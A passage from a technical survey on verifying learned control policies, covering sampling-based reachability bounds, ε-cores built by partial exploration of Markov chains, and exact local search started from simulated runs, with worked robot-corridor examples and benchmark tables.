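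Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, proposed a simple way to draw the outline, and Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, added a safety margin ε. The resulting algorithm, ε-RandUP, works as follows:

1. Draw M starts independently at random from the allowed set, along with any unknown parameters and disturbances.
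2. Simulate the closed loop from each start and record the state at the chosen time, called the endpoint.
3. Take the convex hull of the endpoints, which is the smallest set that contains them and has no dents or holes. In two dimensions it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins.
4. Pad the hull by adding every point within a distance ε of it.

Without the padding, the hull is usually too small. The cart with a disturbance of up to 0.1 metres can be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 metres after one step. A hundred runs might end at positions from −0.57 to 0.58 metres, and the hull would then need 0.03 metres of padding to cover the true range.

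The guarantee needs a Lipschitz constant L, a number such that two endpoints are never more than L times as far apart as their starts. Let D be the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the boundary of the starting set, and let Λ be the lowest probability that a sampled start lands within ε/(2L) of any given boundary point. Then, with probability at least

1 − D(1 − Λ)^M,

the padded hull contains the whole reachable set, and the unpadded hull is within ε of the hull of the true reachable set.

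The probability that none of the M sampled starts falls in a given ball is at most (1 − Λ)^M, so the probability that at least one of the D balls contains no sampled start is at most D(1 − Λ)^M. If every ball contains a sampled start, every boundary start is within ε/L of a sampled one, so its endpoint is within ε of a sampled endpoint.

This argument also assumes that the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the starting set. The assumption fails if the closed loop folds the starting set over itself. For example, if x moves to x² and the starting set runs from −1 to 1, the reachable set runs from 0 to 1, and its endpoint 0 comes from the middle of the starting set. The analyst must then cover the entire starting set with balls, which takes more samples.

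Lew and colleagues calculated how many starts are needed for a system with two state variables, a neural controller with two layers of five units, and a square starting set with sides of 0.5. For ε = 0.02 and L = 1, D is at most 101 and Λ is 0.01, so 1,376 starts on the boundary are enough for a probability of 0.9999. They did not compute L, but set it to 1 because the controller makes the closed loop stable. Stability only means that runs settle eventually, so two nearby runs can still move apart first. With L = 2, the same formula gives about 2,900 starts.

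They also suggest estimating a network's Lipschitz constant by sampling its slope. For a ReLU network, the largest sampled slope equals this constant once every linear region contains a sample. But sampling can easily miss a small region with a steep slope, so this estimate can fail for the same reason as the outline.

ε-RandUP has an advantage over set propagation on long horizons, because simulated runs do not build up approximation errors from step to step. It also keeps unknown constants constant. Lew and Pavone give the example of a state that starts at 1 and doubles at every step or never changes, depending on an unknown parameter. After two steps it is 1 or 4. A method that propagates the set one step at a time and forgets the parameter also includes 2.

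### How a hull hides separate behaviours

Suppose a robot passes a pillar that stands 2 to 3 metres from the left wall of a room 5 metres wide. When the robot is level with the pillar, it is always either 0 to 1 metre or 4 to 5 metres from that wall. The hull of these positions spans 0 to 5 metres, although no run can reach the part between 1 and 4 metres. The hull therefore includes a collision that cannot happen, and an analyst who looks only at the hull sees one behaviour instead of two.

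More samples do not help, because the guarantee is about how close the estimate is to the convex hull of the reachable set, not to the set itself. Lew and Pavone consider this acceptable for many planning programs, which use convex sets anyway. They add that, if the endpoint varies smoothly with the sampled quantities, the reachable set has separate branches only when the starts or parameters come in separate pieces. The analyst can then compute a separate hull for each piece.

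Learned policies often break this smoothness condition. A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions can switch actions abruptly between neighbouring states, and a robot's motion can change abruptly when it touches an obstacle. In the corridor, the analyst would have to know in advance where to split the range of wheel slips, or label the runs by route afterwards and draw a hull for each label. After 1,000 runs, the analyst would have about one run, and possibly none, from which to draw the hull for the side room.

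Another option is to draw a small ball around each endpoint and take the union. This keeps holes and branches visible, but Lew and colleagues point out that it requires samples from the whole starting set, while a hull may need samples only from that set's boundary.

### Outlines that contain most runs

The padding and sample size in ε-RandUP depend on the Lipschitz constant L, which is hard to find for a large network. Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction avoid the need for L by guaranteeing only that the outline contains most runs.

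In scenario optimisation, the analyst chooses a family of shapes, such as boxes, and fits the smallest one to the sampled endpoints. With n state variables and N independent runs, the probability that the next endpoint falls outside the box is at most

2n/(N + 1).

The bound follows from fitting a box to all N + 1 endpoints, including the last one. At most 2n of them are needed to determine its sides. The last endpoint can lie outside the box fitted to the others only if it is one of these, and each endpoint is equally likely to come last, so the probability that it lies outside is at most 2n/(N + 1). With four state variables, 7,999 runs give a bound of 0.001.

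This probability is an average over all the samples the analyst might have drawn. A 95 per cent guarantee for the box actually fitted takes more runs, about 13,100 for the same 0.001. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) lists versions that fit ellipsoids and non-convex shapes.

Conformal prediction calibrates an outline that the analyst has already designed. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend it for learned systems because it makes no assumptions about the model or the shape of the distribution. The analyst gives each run a score, such as the distance between its endpoint and a predicted endpoint, then simulates K new runs and sorts their scores. For an allowed failure probability δ, the bound C is

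C = the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The score of the next run is then at most C with probability at least 1 − δ, since it is equally likely to take any place in the order.

With δ = 0.001 and 9,999 runs, C is the 9,990th smallest score. With fewer than 999 runs, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so the bound is infinite. The score can also describe an entire run, for example by its greatest distance from a planned path. As with the box, the guarantee is an average, in this case over both the calibration runs and the next run, and it requires all the runs to come from the same distribution.

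### Probability missed and distance missed

An outline that contains 99.9 per cent of runs can still miss a reachable position by a large distance. In the corridor, an outline around only routes A and B satisfies a 99.9 per cent guarantee but leaves out the side room. If the far end of that room is 10 metres from the nearer route, the outline misses it by 10 metres.

Let S be the reachable set and Ŝ the estimate. The probability missed is the chance that a new run ends in a part of S outside Ŝ. It is the continuous counterpart of the missing mass. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the nearest point of the other:

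d_H(S, Ŝ) = max( max over s in S of dist(s, Ŝ), max over y in Ŝ of dist(y, S) ).

The first term measures how far the estimate falls short of the reachable set, and the second measures how far it extends outside that set. For the pillar, the hull contains every reachable position, but its midpoint is 1.5 metres from the nearest reachable position, so the Hausdorff distance is 1.5 metres.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the estimate is just the list of sampled endpoints, with no outline around them. If the endpoints have a continuous distribution, a new run has zero probability of landing exactly on an old endpoint, so the probability missed is 1. Yet the endpoints may be so dense that every reachable state is within a millimetre of a sampled endpoint.

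An outline that misses little probability is close to the true reachable set only if every part of that set has enough probability. Liu and colleagues give conditions that ensure this and work out how many runs are needed to bring the outline within a given distance of the set.

### How many runs a given accuracy takes

Liu and colleagues consider a closed loop in continuous time, dx/dt = F(x), with no disturbances. They estimate the set of states that it can occupy at one time T. Their results use the following quantities:

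| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of state variables |
| R | radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set |
| r₀ | smoothness of the starting set |
| L | Lipschitz constant of F |
| T | length of each run |
| ρ | evenness of the sampling, with 1 for uniform sampling |
| r | Hausdorff distance that the analyst will accept |
| δ | allowed probability of exceeding that distance |
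| N | number of independent runs |

The first assumption is that the starting set has no thin spikes. Liu and colleagues require the region outside the set to have a "reach" of at least r₀, which implies that every starting point lies in a ball of radius r₀ contained in the set. A box violates this assumption at its corners unless the analyst rounds them off.

The second is that F has a Lipschitz constant L, so the distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) in time T. (In ε-RandUP, L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole map from start to endpoint, so it corresponds to e^(LT) here.) The third is that the sampling density is everywhere at least ρ times the uniform density.

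An experiment on a two-dimensional system shows why this third condition matters. Liu and colleagues sampled starting points from a disk, first uniformly and then with densities that fell to zero at the edge. Every distribution could produce starting points arbitrarily close to any point of the disk. Even so, after a million runs, one estimator's average error was 0.007 with uniform sampling and 0.18 with the density that fell most steeply, because few of that density's starting points landed near the edge.

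Under these assumptions, and for r up to 2e^(LT)r₀, it is sufficient to have

N ≥ (1/ρ) · (4e^(LT)R/r)^n · [n ln(8e^(LT)R/r) + ln(1/δ)].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every reachable state is then within r of a sampled endpoint. The proof again covers the reachable set with balls and bounds the probability that some ball contains no sampled endpoint. The endpoints themselves all lie in the reachable set, so when this holds, their Hausdorff distance from it is at most r. An estimator that adds padding or fills holes can include unreachable states, so it needs a separate bound on how far those states are from the reachable set.

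The lower bound applies to every way of turning independent endpoints into an estimate. Suppose R is at least 4r₀, r is at most 2^(−(n+1)/n)e^(LT)r₀, δ is below one half, and the number of runs is less than

e^(nLT)·R^n/(2^(n+1)·r^n)·ln(1/(2δ)).

Then, for any estimator, there is a closed loop and a starting set satisfying the assumptions for which the error exceeds r with probability greater than δ.

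This example uses uniform sampling with R = 1, r₀ = 0.25, r = 0.1, LT = 1 and δ = 0.05. The starting set has the volume of a ball of radius 1, the distance between two runs can grow by a factor of up to 2.7, and the analyst wants an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability.

| State variables | Minimum in the worst case | Enough in every case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 213 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 39,000 | 3.4 billion |
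| 6 | 7.3 million | 5.8 × 10¹³ |
| 12 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

At 40 milliseconds per run, as in the corridor, 7.3 million runs take about 3.4 days and 4.6 × 10¹³ runs take about 58,000 years. Each extra state variable multiplies the minimum number of runs by 13.6. Halving r multiplies it by 64 in six dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve.

Liu and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors. This holds for their growth as r shrinks or T increases with n fixed, but their constants differ by a factor of 2 × 8^n. In six dimensions, the sufficient number of samples in the table is eight million times the minimum, so the theorems are of little use for choosing a sample size in practice.

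### What the lower bound leaves open

The proof of the lower bound compares two starting sets, each a ball with one small hole in a different place. The dynamics expand everything evenly, so each hole grows to a radius slightly greater than 2r, and so no estimate can be within r of both reachable sets. A run helps to tell the sets apart only if it lands where one of them has its hole. In the six-dimensional example, the chance of this is about one in 6.3 million per run.

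The required runs are therefore needed to find which of two spots is unreachable. An analyst who counts both spots as reachable has a valid over-approximation whichever spot is unreachable, and the proof sets no minimum number of runs for that. The minimum does apply to an analyst who wants to know which states the policy can't enter as well as which it can.

The bound is also a worst case over all closed loops that meet the assumptions, and a particular one may need far fewer runs. If F(x) = −x, L is 1, but the runs move closer together instead of apart. If only one of six state variables expands, the volume grows by a factor of e^(LT) instead of e^(6LT), which is 2.7 instead of 403 when LT = 1. Liu and colleagues explain that the number of runs for a particular system depends on the least probable neighbourhood of radius r in its reachable set. If that neighbourhood has probability γ, finding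 it takes about 1/γ runs.

A policy that switches abruptly between actions generally violates the theorem's Lipschitz assumption, and then there may be no useful minimum for γ. The corridor is an example, because its side room begins at a sudden change in the robot's route.

Finally, the lower bound applies only to independent runs, not to adaptive sampling, in which earlier results determine where later runs start.

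### Uniform and adversarial sampling on a robot arm

Liu and colleagues tested adaptive sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints. Each joint has an angle and a speed, so the arms have four, six and eight state variables. The controller was a hand-written tracking rule with deliberately weak corrections, not a learned policy. Each starting angle and speed could vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, and each run lasted one second.

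The adaptive method was adversarial sampling, which Lew and Pavone introduced in 2020. It computes the centre and spread of the endpoints so far, then uses the gradient of the simulation to shift each start so that its endpoint moves farther from the centre. If a start leaves the allowed set, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point.

For both methods, Liu and colleagues drew the convex hull of the endpoints and fitted a straight line to the Hausdorff error against the number of runs on log-log axes. A slope of −0.5 would mean that quadrupling the number of runs halves the error.

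| State variables | Slope, uniform | Runs needed to halve the error | Slope, adversarial | Runs needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | × 12 | −0.354 | × 7 |
| 6 | −0.209 | × 27 | −0.270 | × 13 |
| 8 | −0.166 | × 65 | −0.222 | × 23 |

Both methods get worse as the number of state variables, n, grows, but not as much as the worst-case bounds allow. If the error shrank in proportion to N^(−1/n), as in the bounds, where N is the number of runs, halving it would take 16, 64 and 256 times as many runs for n = 4, 6 and 8. The error also grew only slowly with the length of the run, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the controller keeping the runs close to one another.

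They conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Their slopes suggest a larger benefit, since a better constant alone would shift the line without making it steeper. The adversarial slopes do also flatten as dimensions are added, but three systems and at most 3,000 runs are too few to tell how either method would behave in twelve dimensions.

Adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39, 36 and 31 per cent on the three arms with 3,000 runs. With only three runs, it increased the error by up to 5 per cent on the two larger arms, because the starting points clustered in a few extreme directions. The reduced error on the eight-variable arm was still about 0.08, nearly as large as the 0.1 by which each starting value could vary.

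Adversarial sampling searches for endpoints far from the centre, so it is poorly suited to finding holes in the middle of a reachable set. It also relies on small changes in the start visibly changing the endpoint. In the corridor, slips of 3 and 3.9 centimetres both lead to route B, so the gradient does not show that slips begin to lead to the side room at 4 centimetres.

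## Partial exploration with a proved bound on what was left out

An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can leave the corridor's million-state side room unexplored and still prove how rarely a run enters it.

A list of visited states isn't enough for this. After one run on route A and one on route B, the list would be the same whether the robot took a third route once in 1,000 runs or once in three. The program therefore keeps a fuller record:

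- the explored states, for which it has run the policy and looked up every possible successor and its probability
- the frontier, which contains the successors it has not yet explored
- for each explored state s, an upper bound U(s) on the probability that a run from s ever reaches an unexplored state.

As in a complete listing, the program adds the side room's entrance to the frontier as soon as it explores the junction, even if no sampled run has gone there.

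*Of Cores* (Křetínský and Meggendorfer, 2019) defines an ε-core as a set of states that the system has a probability below ε of ever leaving. The explored states form an ε-core once U(start) falls below ε.

### Building a core from sampled paths

Křetínský and Meggendorfer designed their algorithm for full decision processes, where U has to hold for every possible choice of actions. When a policy has already fixed the choices, the algorithm takes a simpler form on the induced Markov chain:

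1. Mark the initial state as explored and set U to 1 for every state.
2. Sample a path, choosing each successor s′ with probability proportional to P_π(s, s′) × U(s′).
3. Add the states on the path to the explored states, and their unexplored successors to the frontier.
4. Look for closed loops, which are sets of explored states that no run ever leaves, and set U to 0 in them.
5. Go back along the path from its end and update each state by the rule U(s) ← min( U(s), Σ P_π(s, s′) U(s′) ), where the sum runs over all successors.
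6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until U(start) is below ε.

In the four-state example with the policy that picks a0, the first path might be 0, 1, 2. State 2, the goal, leads only to itself, so U(2) = 0. State 3 is unexplored, so U(3) stays at 1. Working backwards gives U(1) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and U(0) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.14. If ε is 0.2, the program stops here, having explored three of the four states and proved that a run leaves them with probability at most 0.14.

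If ε is 0.1, the algorithm samples another path. The goal now has weight zero, so the path must go from 0 to 1 and then to 3. An ordinary simulation would take that path in only 14 per cent of runs. Multiplying the transition probability by U directs the sampling towards states that are likely to occur and may still lead somewhere new.

### Why the choice of path cannot spoil the bound

Let p(s) be the true probability that a run from s ever reaches an unexplored state. A run from an explored state must first move to one of its successors, so p(s) = Σ P_π(s, s′) p(s′). If U is at least p at every successor, the weighted average of the U values is at least p(s), so an update never lowers U(s) below p(s).

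Adding states to the explored set also keeps U a valid upper bound on p. A run that leaves the larger set must have left the smaller one too, so exploring more cannot raise p. Since U starts at 1, which no probability exceeds, it remains valid throughout.

This argument holds however the program chose the path, because the path determines only which states the program adds and which bounds it updates. A tester can so start paths in the middle of the corridor or choose rare successors. This would invalidate a Good–Turing estimate, but here it affects only the running time. To guarantee that the search ends, the sampling must eventually reach every frontier state and keep returning to explored states where U is above zero. In the worst case, the program explores the entire model.

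### Why closed loops need special treatment

Suppose the robot stops at the goal and stays there. The goal's only successor is itself, so the update gives U(goal) = 1 × U(goal), and U(goal) remains 1 however often the program repeats the update. This value passes back along the route, so U(start) never falls, although no run from the goal can reach anything new. If the robot instead circles through three states forever, each state keeps U = 1 because the next one has U = 1. Setting all three to zero would also satisfy the equations, and zero is the correct value.

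Updates alone can't find that solution, so the program also examines the graph. If a set of explored states has no transition out of it, a run that enters the set never reaches an unexplored state, and the program can safely set U to 0.

Loops are harder to handle when the actions are not yet fixed, because a loop can then have exits. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, give an example with two states that can lead to each other. The best possible chance of reaching the target from either state is 0.5, but the upper bound stays at 1 because going to the other state always looks better. They solve this by merging the loop into a single state and keeping only the actions that lead out of it.

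### One core answers every reachability question

An analyst can use an ε-core alone to estimate the probability that a run ever reaches R, where R is any set of states, such as all collisions. The estimate is the probability that a run reaches R and never leaves the core. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that this estimate never exceeds the true probability and is less than ε below it.

To see why, we can divide the runs that reach R into those that never leave the core and those that do. The calculation omits only the second group, whose total probability is below ε because the probability that a run leaves the core is below ε.

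The converse also holds. If a set of states is not an ε-core, let R be all the states outside it. A calculation inside the set gives zero for the probability of reaching R, while the true probability is at least ε. Therefore, if calculations inside a set give every such probability to within ε, the set must be an ε-core.

In the four-state example, the core {0, 1, 2} gives the exact probability of reaching the goal, 0.86, but gives 0 for the probability of failure, which is actually 0.14. Both errors are below the chosen ε of 0.2.

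Křetínský and Meggendorfer extend the result to temporal logic and long-run average reward, because both reduce to reachability questions and an analysis of the loops where runs end up. The method can also work on a model with infinitely many states if the model has a finite core.

### The corridor in two paths

Suppose that routes A and B are simple lines of 40 states each and that ε is 0.01. The first sampled path takes route A with probability 0.9. If it does, U becomes 0 along the whole route, and U(start) falls to 0.1. The next path can't take route A again, because its weight is zero, so it takes route B with probability 0.099/0.1 = 0.99. U(start) then falls to 0.001 and the program stops.

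The exploration has queried the policy in about 80 states, which takes 0.08 seconds, and has never built the million states of the side room. Anything that happens only in that room has probability at most 0.001. The true probability of getting stuck in the earlier example was 0.00001, so this bound is a hundred times too high, but it is proved and needs no statistical confidence level. With simulation alone, the analyst would need about 300 fresh runs, none showing a new behaviour, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the missing mass is below 0.01.

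A stricter ε can require much more computation. With ε = 0.0001, the program has to explore enough of the side room that more than nine-tenths of all visits stay entirely within the explored part. That might take a few hundred states if the robot usually follows the same path through the clutter, or most of the million if its visits are spread evenly.

### Bounds for a single question

Křetínský and Meggendorfer developed their method from the 2014 work of Brázdil and colleagues, who had adapted a planning algorithm called bounded real-time dynamic programming. Each run of the 2014 method bounds the probability of reaching one chosen target. It keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U, and stops when they differ by less than ε at the initial state. L is calculated as if the target is never reached from an unexplored state, and U as if it always is.

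Answering a single question can require much less exploration than building a core. An analyst who asks only whether the robot reaches the junction does not need to explore beyond it. The conference version of *Of Cores* claimed that almost any question requires a core, but its authors and reviewers independently found a counterexample, and the extended version corrects the claim.

The difference can be large. On a model of two wireless stations sharing a channel, with 345,000 states, Brázdil and colleagues answered one question in about half a second. Křetínský and Meggendorfer took 74 seconds to build a core for a wireless model with the same number of states, and the core contained all of them.

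The 2014 method was also much faster than building the full model. For a version of the wireless model with 5 million states, it took 0.43 seconds, while the fastest engine of the model checker PRISM took 83 seconds. On average, it visited about a thousandth of the states.

The choice of path mattered most for rare events. In the mer benchmark, sampling successors by probability alone took 11 seconds at one setting, but 67 seconds at another that made some crucial states unlikely. Choosing the successor with the widest gap between U and L took under 3 seconds at both settings.

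*Playing Games with your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) describes PET2, a later program of this kind that also handles two-player games. With a time limit of one minute, PET2 and Storm's partial-exploration engine both solved 27 problems, PET2 alone solved another 29, and Storm alone solved one. Storm was about three times as fast on the 27 problems that both solved. The paper also compares partial with complete exploration inside PET2 and reports differences of up to an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the structure of the model.

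### How much smaller the cores were

Křetínský and Meggendorfer tested their algorithm with ε = 0.000001, a 15-minute time limit and 8 gigabytes of memory. In the airplane model, which they built by hand, cosmic radiation causes a dangerous computer error with probability 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, which leads to a large set of recovery states. The other models come from PRISM's benchmark suite. Zeroconf is a protocol devices use to choose network addresses, brp is a file transfer with a limited number of retries, wlan is the wireless model, and cyclin describes molecules that control cell division.

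| Model | Full model: states, time | Core: states, time |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 5 probes | 496,291, 13 s | 820, 1 s |
| Zeroconf, 15 probes | 4.7 million, 120 s | 766, 1 s |
| Airplane, one way, smaller recovery region | 10,208, 1 s | 6, under 1 s |
| Airplane, one way, larger recovery region | out of memory | 6, under 1 s |
| Airplane, return flights, smaller recovery region | 20,413, 1 s | not finished |
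| Brp, 10 retries | 2,933, under 1 s | 1,437, 1 s |
| Brp, 1,000 retries | 261,323, 8 s | 1,437, 1 s |
| Wlan | 345,000, 8 s | 345,000, 74 s |
| Cyclin, 4 molecules | 431,101, 18 s | not finished |

In zeroconf and brp, a run reaches most states only after a long series of collisions or lost messages. Raising the number of probes or retries adds states that almost no run reaches, so the model grows while the core stays about the same size. On wlan, the algorithm saved nothing and took nine times as long as building the full model.

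Savings were uncommon across the benchmark suite of 215 model instances. With the sampling rule from step 2, the algorithm failed on 42 per cent of the instances even though the full model could be built within the limits, and it succeeded on 7 per cent where the full model could not be built. Where both succeeded, the core contained 75 per cent of the states on average. Fourteen of the 20 model families showed no reduction. Sampling by plain probabilities did worse, failing on 61 per cent of the instances where full construction succeeded.

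Křetínský and Meggendorfer attribute the poor savings mainly to the benchmarks, many of which are abstract protocols that use randomness only to break ties. In one of them, the smallest probability is about a tenth, so hardly any state is improbable enough to omit. They expect better results for models that include hardware failures, sensor noise and transmission errors. A realistic robot model would contain many such events, but the benchmarks don't test whether the savings would be larger for such a model.

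Even when a small core exists, the algorithm may not find the smallest one. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that deciding whether a decision process has an ε-core of a given size is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the model's size.

Their proof turns a map of roads and towns into a decision process. The first action picks a road, which then leads to each of the two towns at its ends with probability ε/2. If a set omits both towns, the probability of leaving it is ε, which is too high, so a core must contain at least one end of every road. Finding the smallest core therefore means finding the smallest set of towns that includes an end of every road, a well-known hard problem. The proof relies on the free choice of a road. Whether the problem is also hard for Markov chains, and so for a fixed policy, is open. The difficulty of finding the smallest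 core matters little in practice, since the theorem applies to an ε-core of any size.

### Systems that keep returning

Suppose someone carries the robot back to the start of the corridor after each trip. On each trip it enters the side room with probability 0.001, so over unlimited trips it is certain to enter eventually, and an ε-core must now include the room. If every state is reachable from every other, each state eventually occurs with probability 1 and the only core is the whole system.

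This is why the airplane with return flights was so difficult. The dangerous error is practically certain to happen eventually, so a core must include at least part of the recovery region. The sampling rarely goes there, and even if the program had finished exploring the region, each update could lower U for the flight by only one part in 10¹⁰. Reducing U from 1 to one in a million would take at least 140 billion updates. For a fixed policy, the analyst could avoid this delay by solving the equations for the explored chain directly, but the core would still have to include the states that a run is certain to reach.

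Křetínský and Meggendorfer instead propose a step-bounded core, a set of states that the system has a probability below ε of leaving within n steps. In the corridor, the probability of entering the side room within ten trips, or about 400 steps, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996. A 400-step core with ε = 0.01 can therefore still omit the room. Over eleven trips, the probability exceeds 0.01.

The theorem carries over to questions about what happens within n steps. The algorithm changes only in that U now depends on the number of steps left, r:

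U(s, r) = Σ P_π(s, s′) U(s′, r − 1).

With no steps left, U is 0 for explored states and 1 for unexplored ones.

Storing a separate value for every r would take n times as much memory. But U can only grow with r, so the program can store every fifth value and use the next higher stored value for the steps in between. This keeps the bound valid but makes it looser, and the excess can build up enough to keep U(start) from ever falling below ε. To prevent that, Křetínský and Meggendorfer's program recalculates the exact values from time to time.

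They built 100-step cores for the models that had given the original method trouble:

| Model | Full model: states, time | 100-step core: states, time |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, return flights, smaller recovery region | 20,413, 1 s | 33, under 1 s |
| Wlan | 345,000, 8 s | 35,998, 46 s |
| Cyclin, 4 molecules | 431,101, 18 s | 11,465, 4 s |
| Cyclin, 5 molecules | 2.3 million, 118 s | 36,613, 13 s |

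The wlan core has about a tenth of the full model's states but took longer to build, so it saves time only if the analyst uses it for enough later questions.

A step-bounded core can also be useful beyond its step bound. The analyst keeps the set fixed and calculates the probability of leaving it within N steps as N grows. Křetínský and Meggendorfer call this curve the core's stability. For the wlan core, the curve levels off at about 1.7 per cent and stays there up to 10,000 steps. For the smaller cyclin model, it keeps rising and reaches about 5.5 per cent after 500 additional steps.

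A 200-step core of the smaller cyclin model, with ε relaxed to 0.001, also gave bounds on the answer to a question about 1,000 steps. Building the core and calculating the bounds took 3 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for the full model. The precision of such bounds depends on how often runs leave the core, and further calculation on the same core can't improve it.

### Unknown transition probabilities

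All these proofs depend on the probabilities in the model. If the robot actually enters the side room once in 100 runs, the bound of 0.001 is wrong. If the analyst knows only a range for each probability, each update can use whichever values in the range make U largest. For example, if the analyst knows only that the side room's probability is below 0.002, the final bound in the corridor is 0.002.

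If the analyst knows no transition probabilities and can only draw samples, the guarantee becomes statistical. Brázdil and colleagues' second algorithm gives upper and lower bounds that are both correct with a chosen probability. It needs to be given an upper limit on the number of states and a positive lower limit, p_min, on the probability of any possible transition. It averages the bounds of sampled successors instead of computing the exact weighted sum, and it needs many samples per state. For a chain with a million states, an estimation error of 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, their formula gives about 20 million visits to a state before each update of its bound. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), an extended and corrected version of the earlier paper, describes the algorithm's main contribution as proving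 that such a guarantee is possible at all.

Some questions can't be answered without prior knowledge such as p_min. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that, in general, samples alone can't certify that a system reaches its goal with probability 1, because a transition into a trap might be too rare to have appeared in any sample. If p_min is known, certification becomes possible because the analyst can calculate how many samples would almost certainly reveal every transition.

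### Rare events with severe consequences

A core leaves out improbable states, regardless of how much harm they could cause. In a fleet of 500 robots that each make 20 trips a day, about ten robots a day would enter the side room. If people work there, a bound of 0.001 per trip might not be acceptable.

The entrance to the side room is on the recorded frontier, so the analyst knows the room exists and how likely the robot is to go there, but not what happens inside. The program can resume from the same record with a smaller ε. It can also start from any set of states that includes the initial one, so the analyst can add dangerous states by hand, however improbable. If exploring them would take too long, the analyst can count everything unexplored as a failure. In the corridor, this gives a failure probability of at most 0.001, provided nothing goes wrong on routes A and B.

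For a very strict safety target, the core may have to be almost as large as the reachable set. Showing that a disaster has probability below 10⁻⁹ by leaving its states out of the core requires an ε of at most 10⁻⁹, so the core must include every region that a run enters with at least that probability.

### Use with neural policies

Nobody appears to have published a test of ε-cores on a neural policy. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) includes no partial-exploration method in its table of tools. In the closest work on neural policies, Gross and Spieker build every state that a policy can reach. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead groups states into regions, bounds the probability of each action within a region, and follows the regions for a fixed number of steps.

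There is no obvious technical obstacle to combining cores with neural policies, since the algorithm needs the same kind of model as a complete listing does. It runs the network only in explored states, so slow policies could benefit most. With the slowest language model in the earlier experiments, routes A and B together would take about 20 hours, and the side room would take 28 years.

Cores could also help with stochastic policies. Many of the states such a policy can reach may require several improbable actions in a row, and a core could omit those states, at least over a short horizon. Rare actions become more likely to occur over a long horizon. An action with probability 0.0001 per step has a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 40 steps and a 9.5 per cent chance in 1,000 steps.

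## Exact local search started from simulated runs

Partial exploration works outwards from the initial state, so it can take a very long time to find a failure a thousand steps into a run. Simulation gets that far easily but follows only one continuation. The oldest way to combine the two is to simulate a run and then search every continuation for a few steps from a state it reached:

1. Simulate the closed loop from an allowed start and save some of the states it enters.
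2. Restore the simulator to one of the saved states.
3. Try every possible disturbance there, then every disturbance from each resulting state, and so on to a chosen depth. The policy picks the action each time.
4. If a failure appears, record the run and the disturbances that led to it. Otherwise, pick another saved state or simulate a new run.

The search chooses the disturbances but never overrides the policy, so any failure it finds is one the policy can actually reach. For a stochastic policy, it also branches over the possible actions, as complete enumeration does.

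### A failure that needs six exact disturbances

Suppose four disturbances are possible at each step, all equally likely, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. One run in 100 ends in a dangerous state, from which only one sequence of six disturbances makes the robot fail. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of that length, so a tester who continues each run at random for six more steps needs about 410,000 runs on average to see the failure.

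An exact search from the end of a run covers 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4,096 = 5,461 states, which takes 5,460 simulated steps. It finds the failure whenever a run ends in a dangerous state, so it needs 100 runs on average. The tester could also save the last state of each run and try 1,000 random continuations from it. The times below assume 1 millisecond per step.

| From the end of each run | Average runs needed | Steps per run | Total steps | Time |
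|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random continuation | 409,600 | 1,006 | 412 million | 4.8 days |
| 1,000 random continuations | 462 | 7,000 | 3.2 million | 54 min |
| Every continuation | 100 | 6,460 | 646,000 | 11 min |

Most of the saving comes from restarting at a saved state, which avoids simulating the first 1,000 steps again. Exact search adds a further fivefold speedup and gives a proof for each state searched, whereas 1,000 random continuations from a dangerous state miss the failure 78 per cent of the time.

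The proof covers every continuation of up to six steps from the chosen states. It doesn't cover a failure that needs seven disturbances, or one that branches off at step 500 when the tester searches only from the end. It also proves nothing about states that no run has reached. If 1 per cent of runs end in a dangerous state, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 runs will. If all 100 searches find nothing, the tester can conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 3 per cent of runs end in a dangerous state.

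In the corridor, one run along route A passes through the junction. A one-step search from each state on that run finds the entrance to the side room, because the search includes the large slip however improbable it is. Simulation alone needs 2,995 runs for a 95 per cent chance of entering the room. However, the states where the robot gets stuck may be far beyond the entrance, and a short search would miss them.

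### Origins in chip design

This approach comes from the verification of digital chips. A chip's state is the content of its latches, which are one-bit memory cells, and its inputs correspond to the disturbances.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues proposed two forerunners of this approach in *On Combining Formal and Informal Verification* (1997). Saturated simulation computes all successors of a set of states exactly but keeps only a few representatives. The designer marks some latches as control latches, and the program keeps one state for each combination of their values. The version in the table keeps one state for each transition between combinations instead. The table gives the number of control combinations that each method reached on two microprocessors.

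| Processor | Complete exact search | Saturated simulation | Random simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viper | 23 in 2,000 s | 236 in 2,000 s | 121 in 86,616 s |
| 8085 | 1,233 in 1,000 s | 1,696 in 1,000 s | 705 in 99,143 s |

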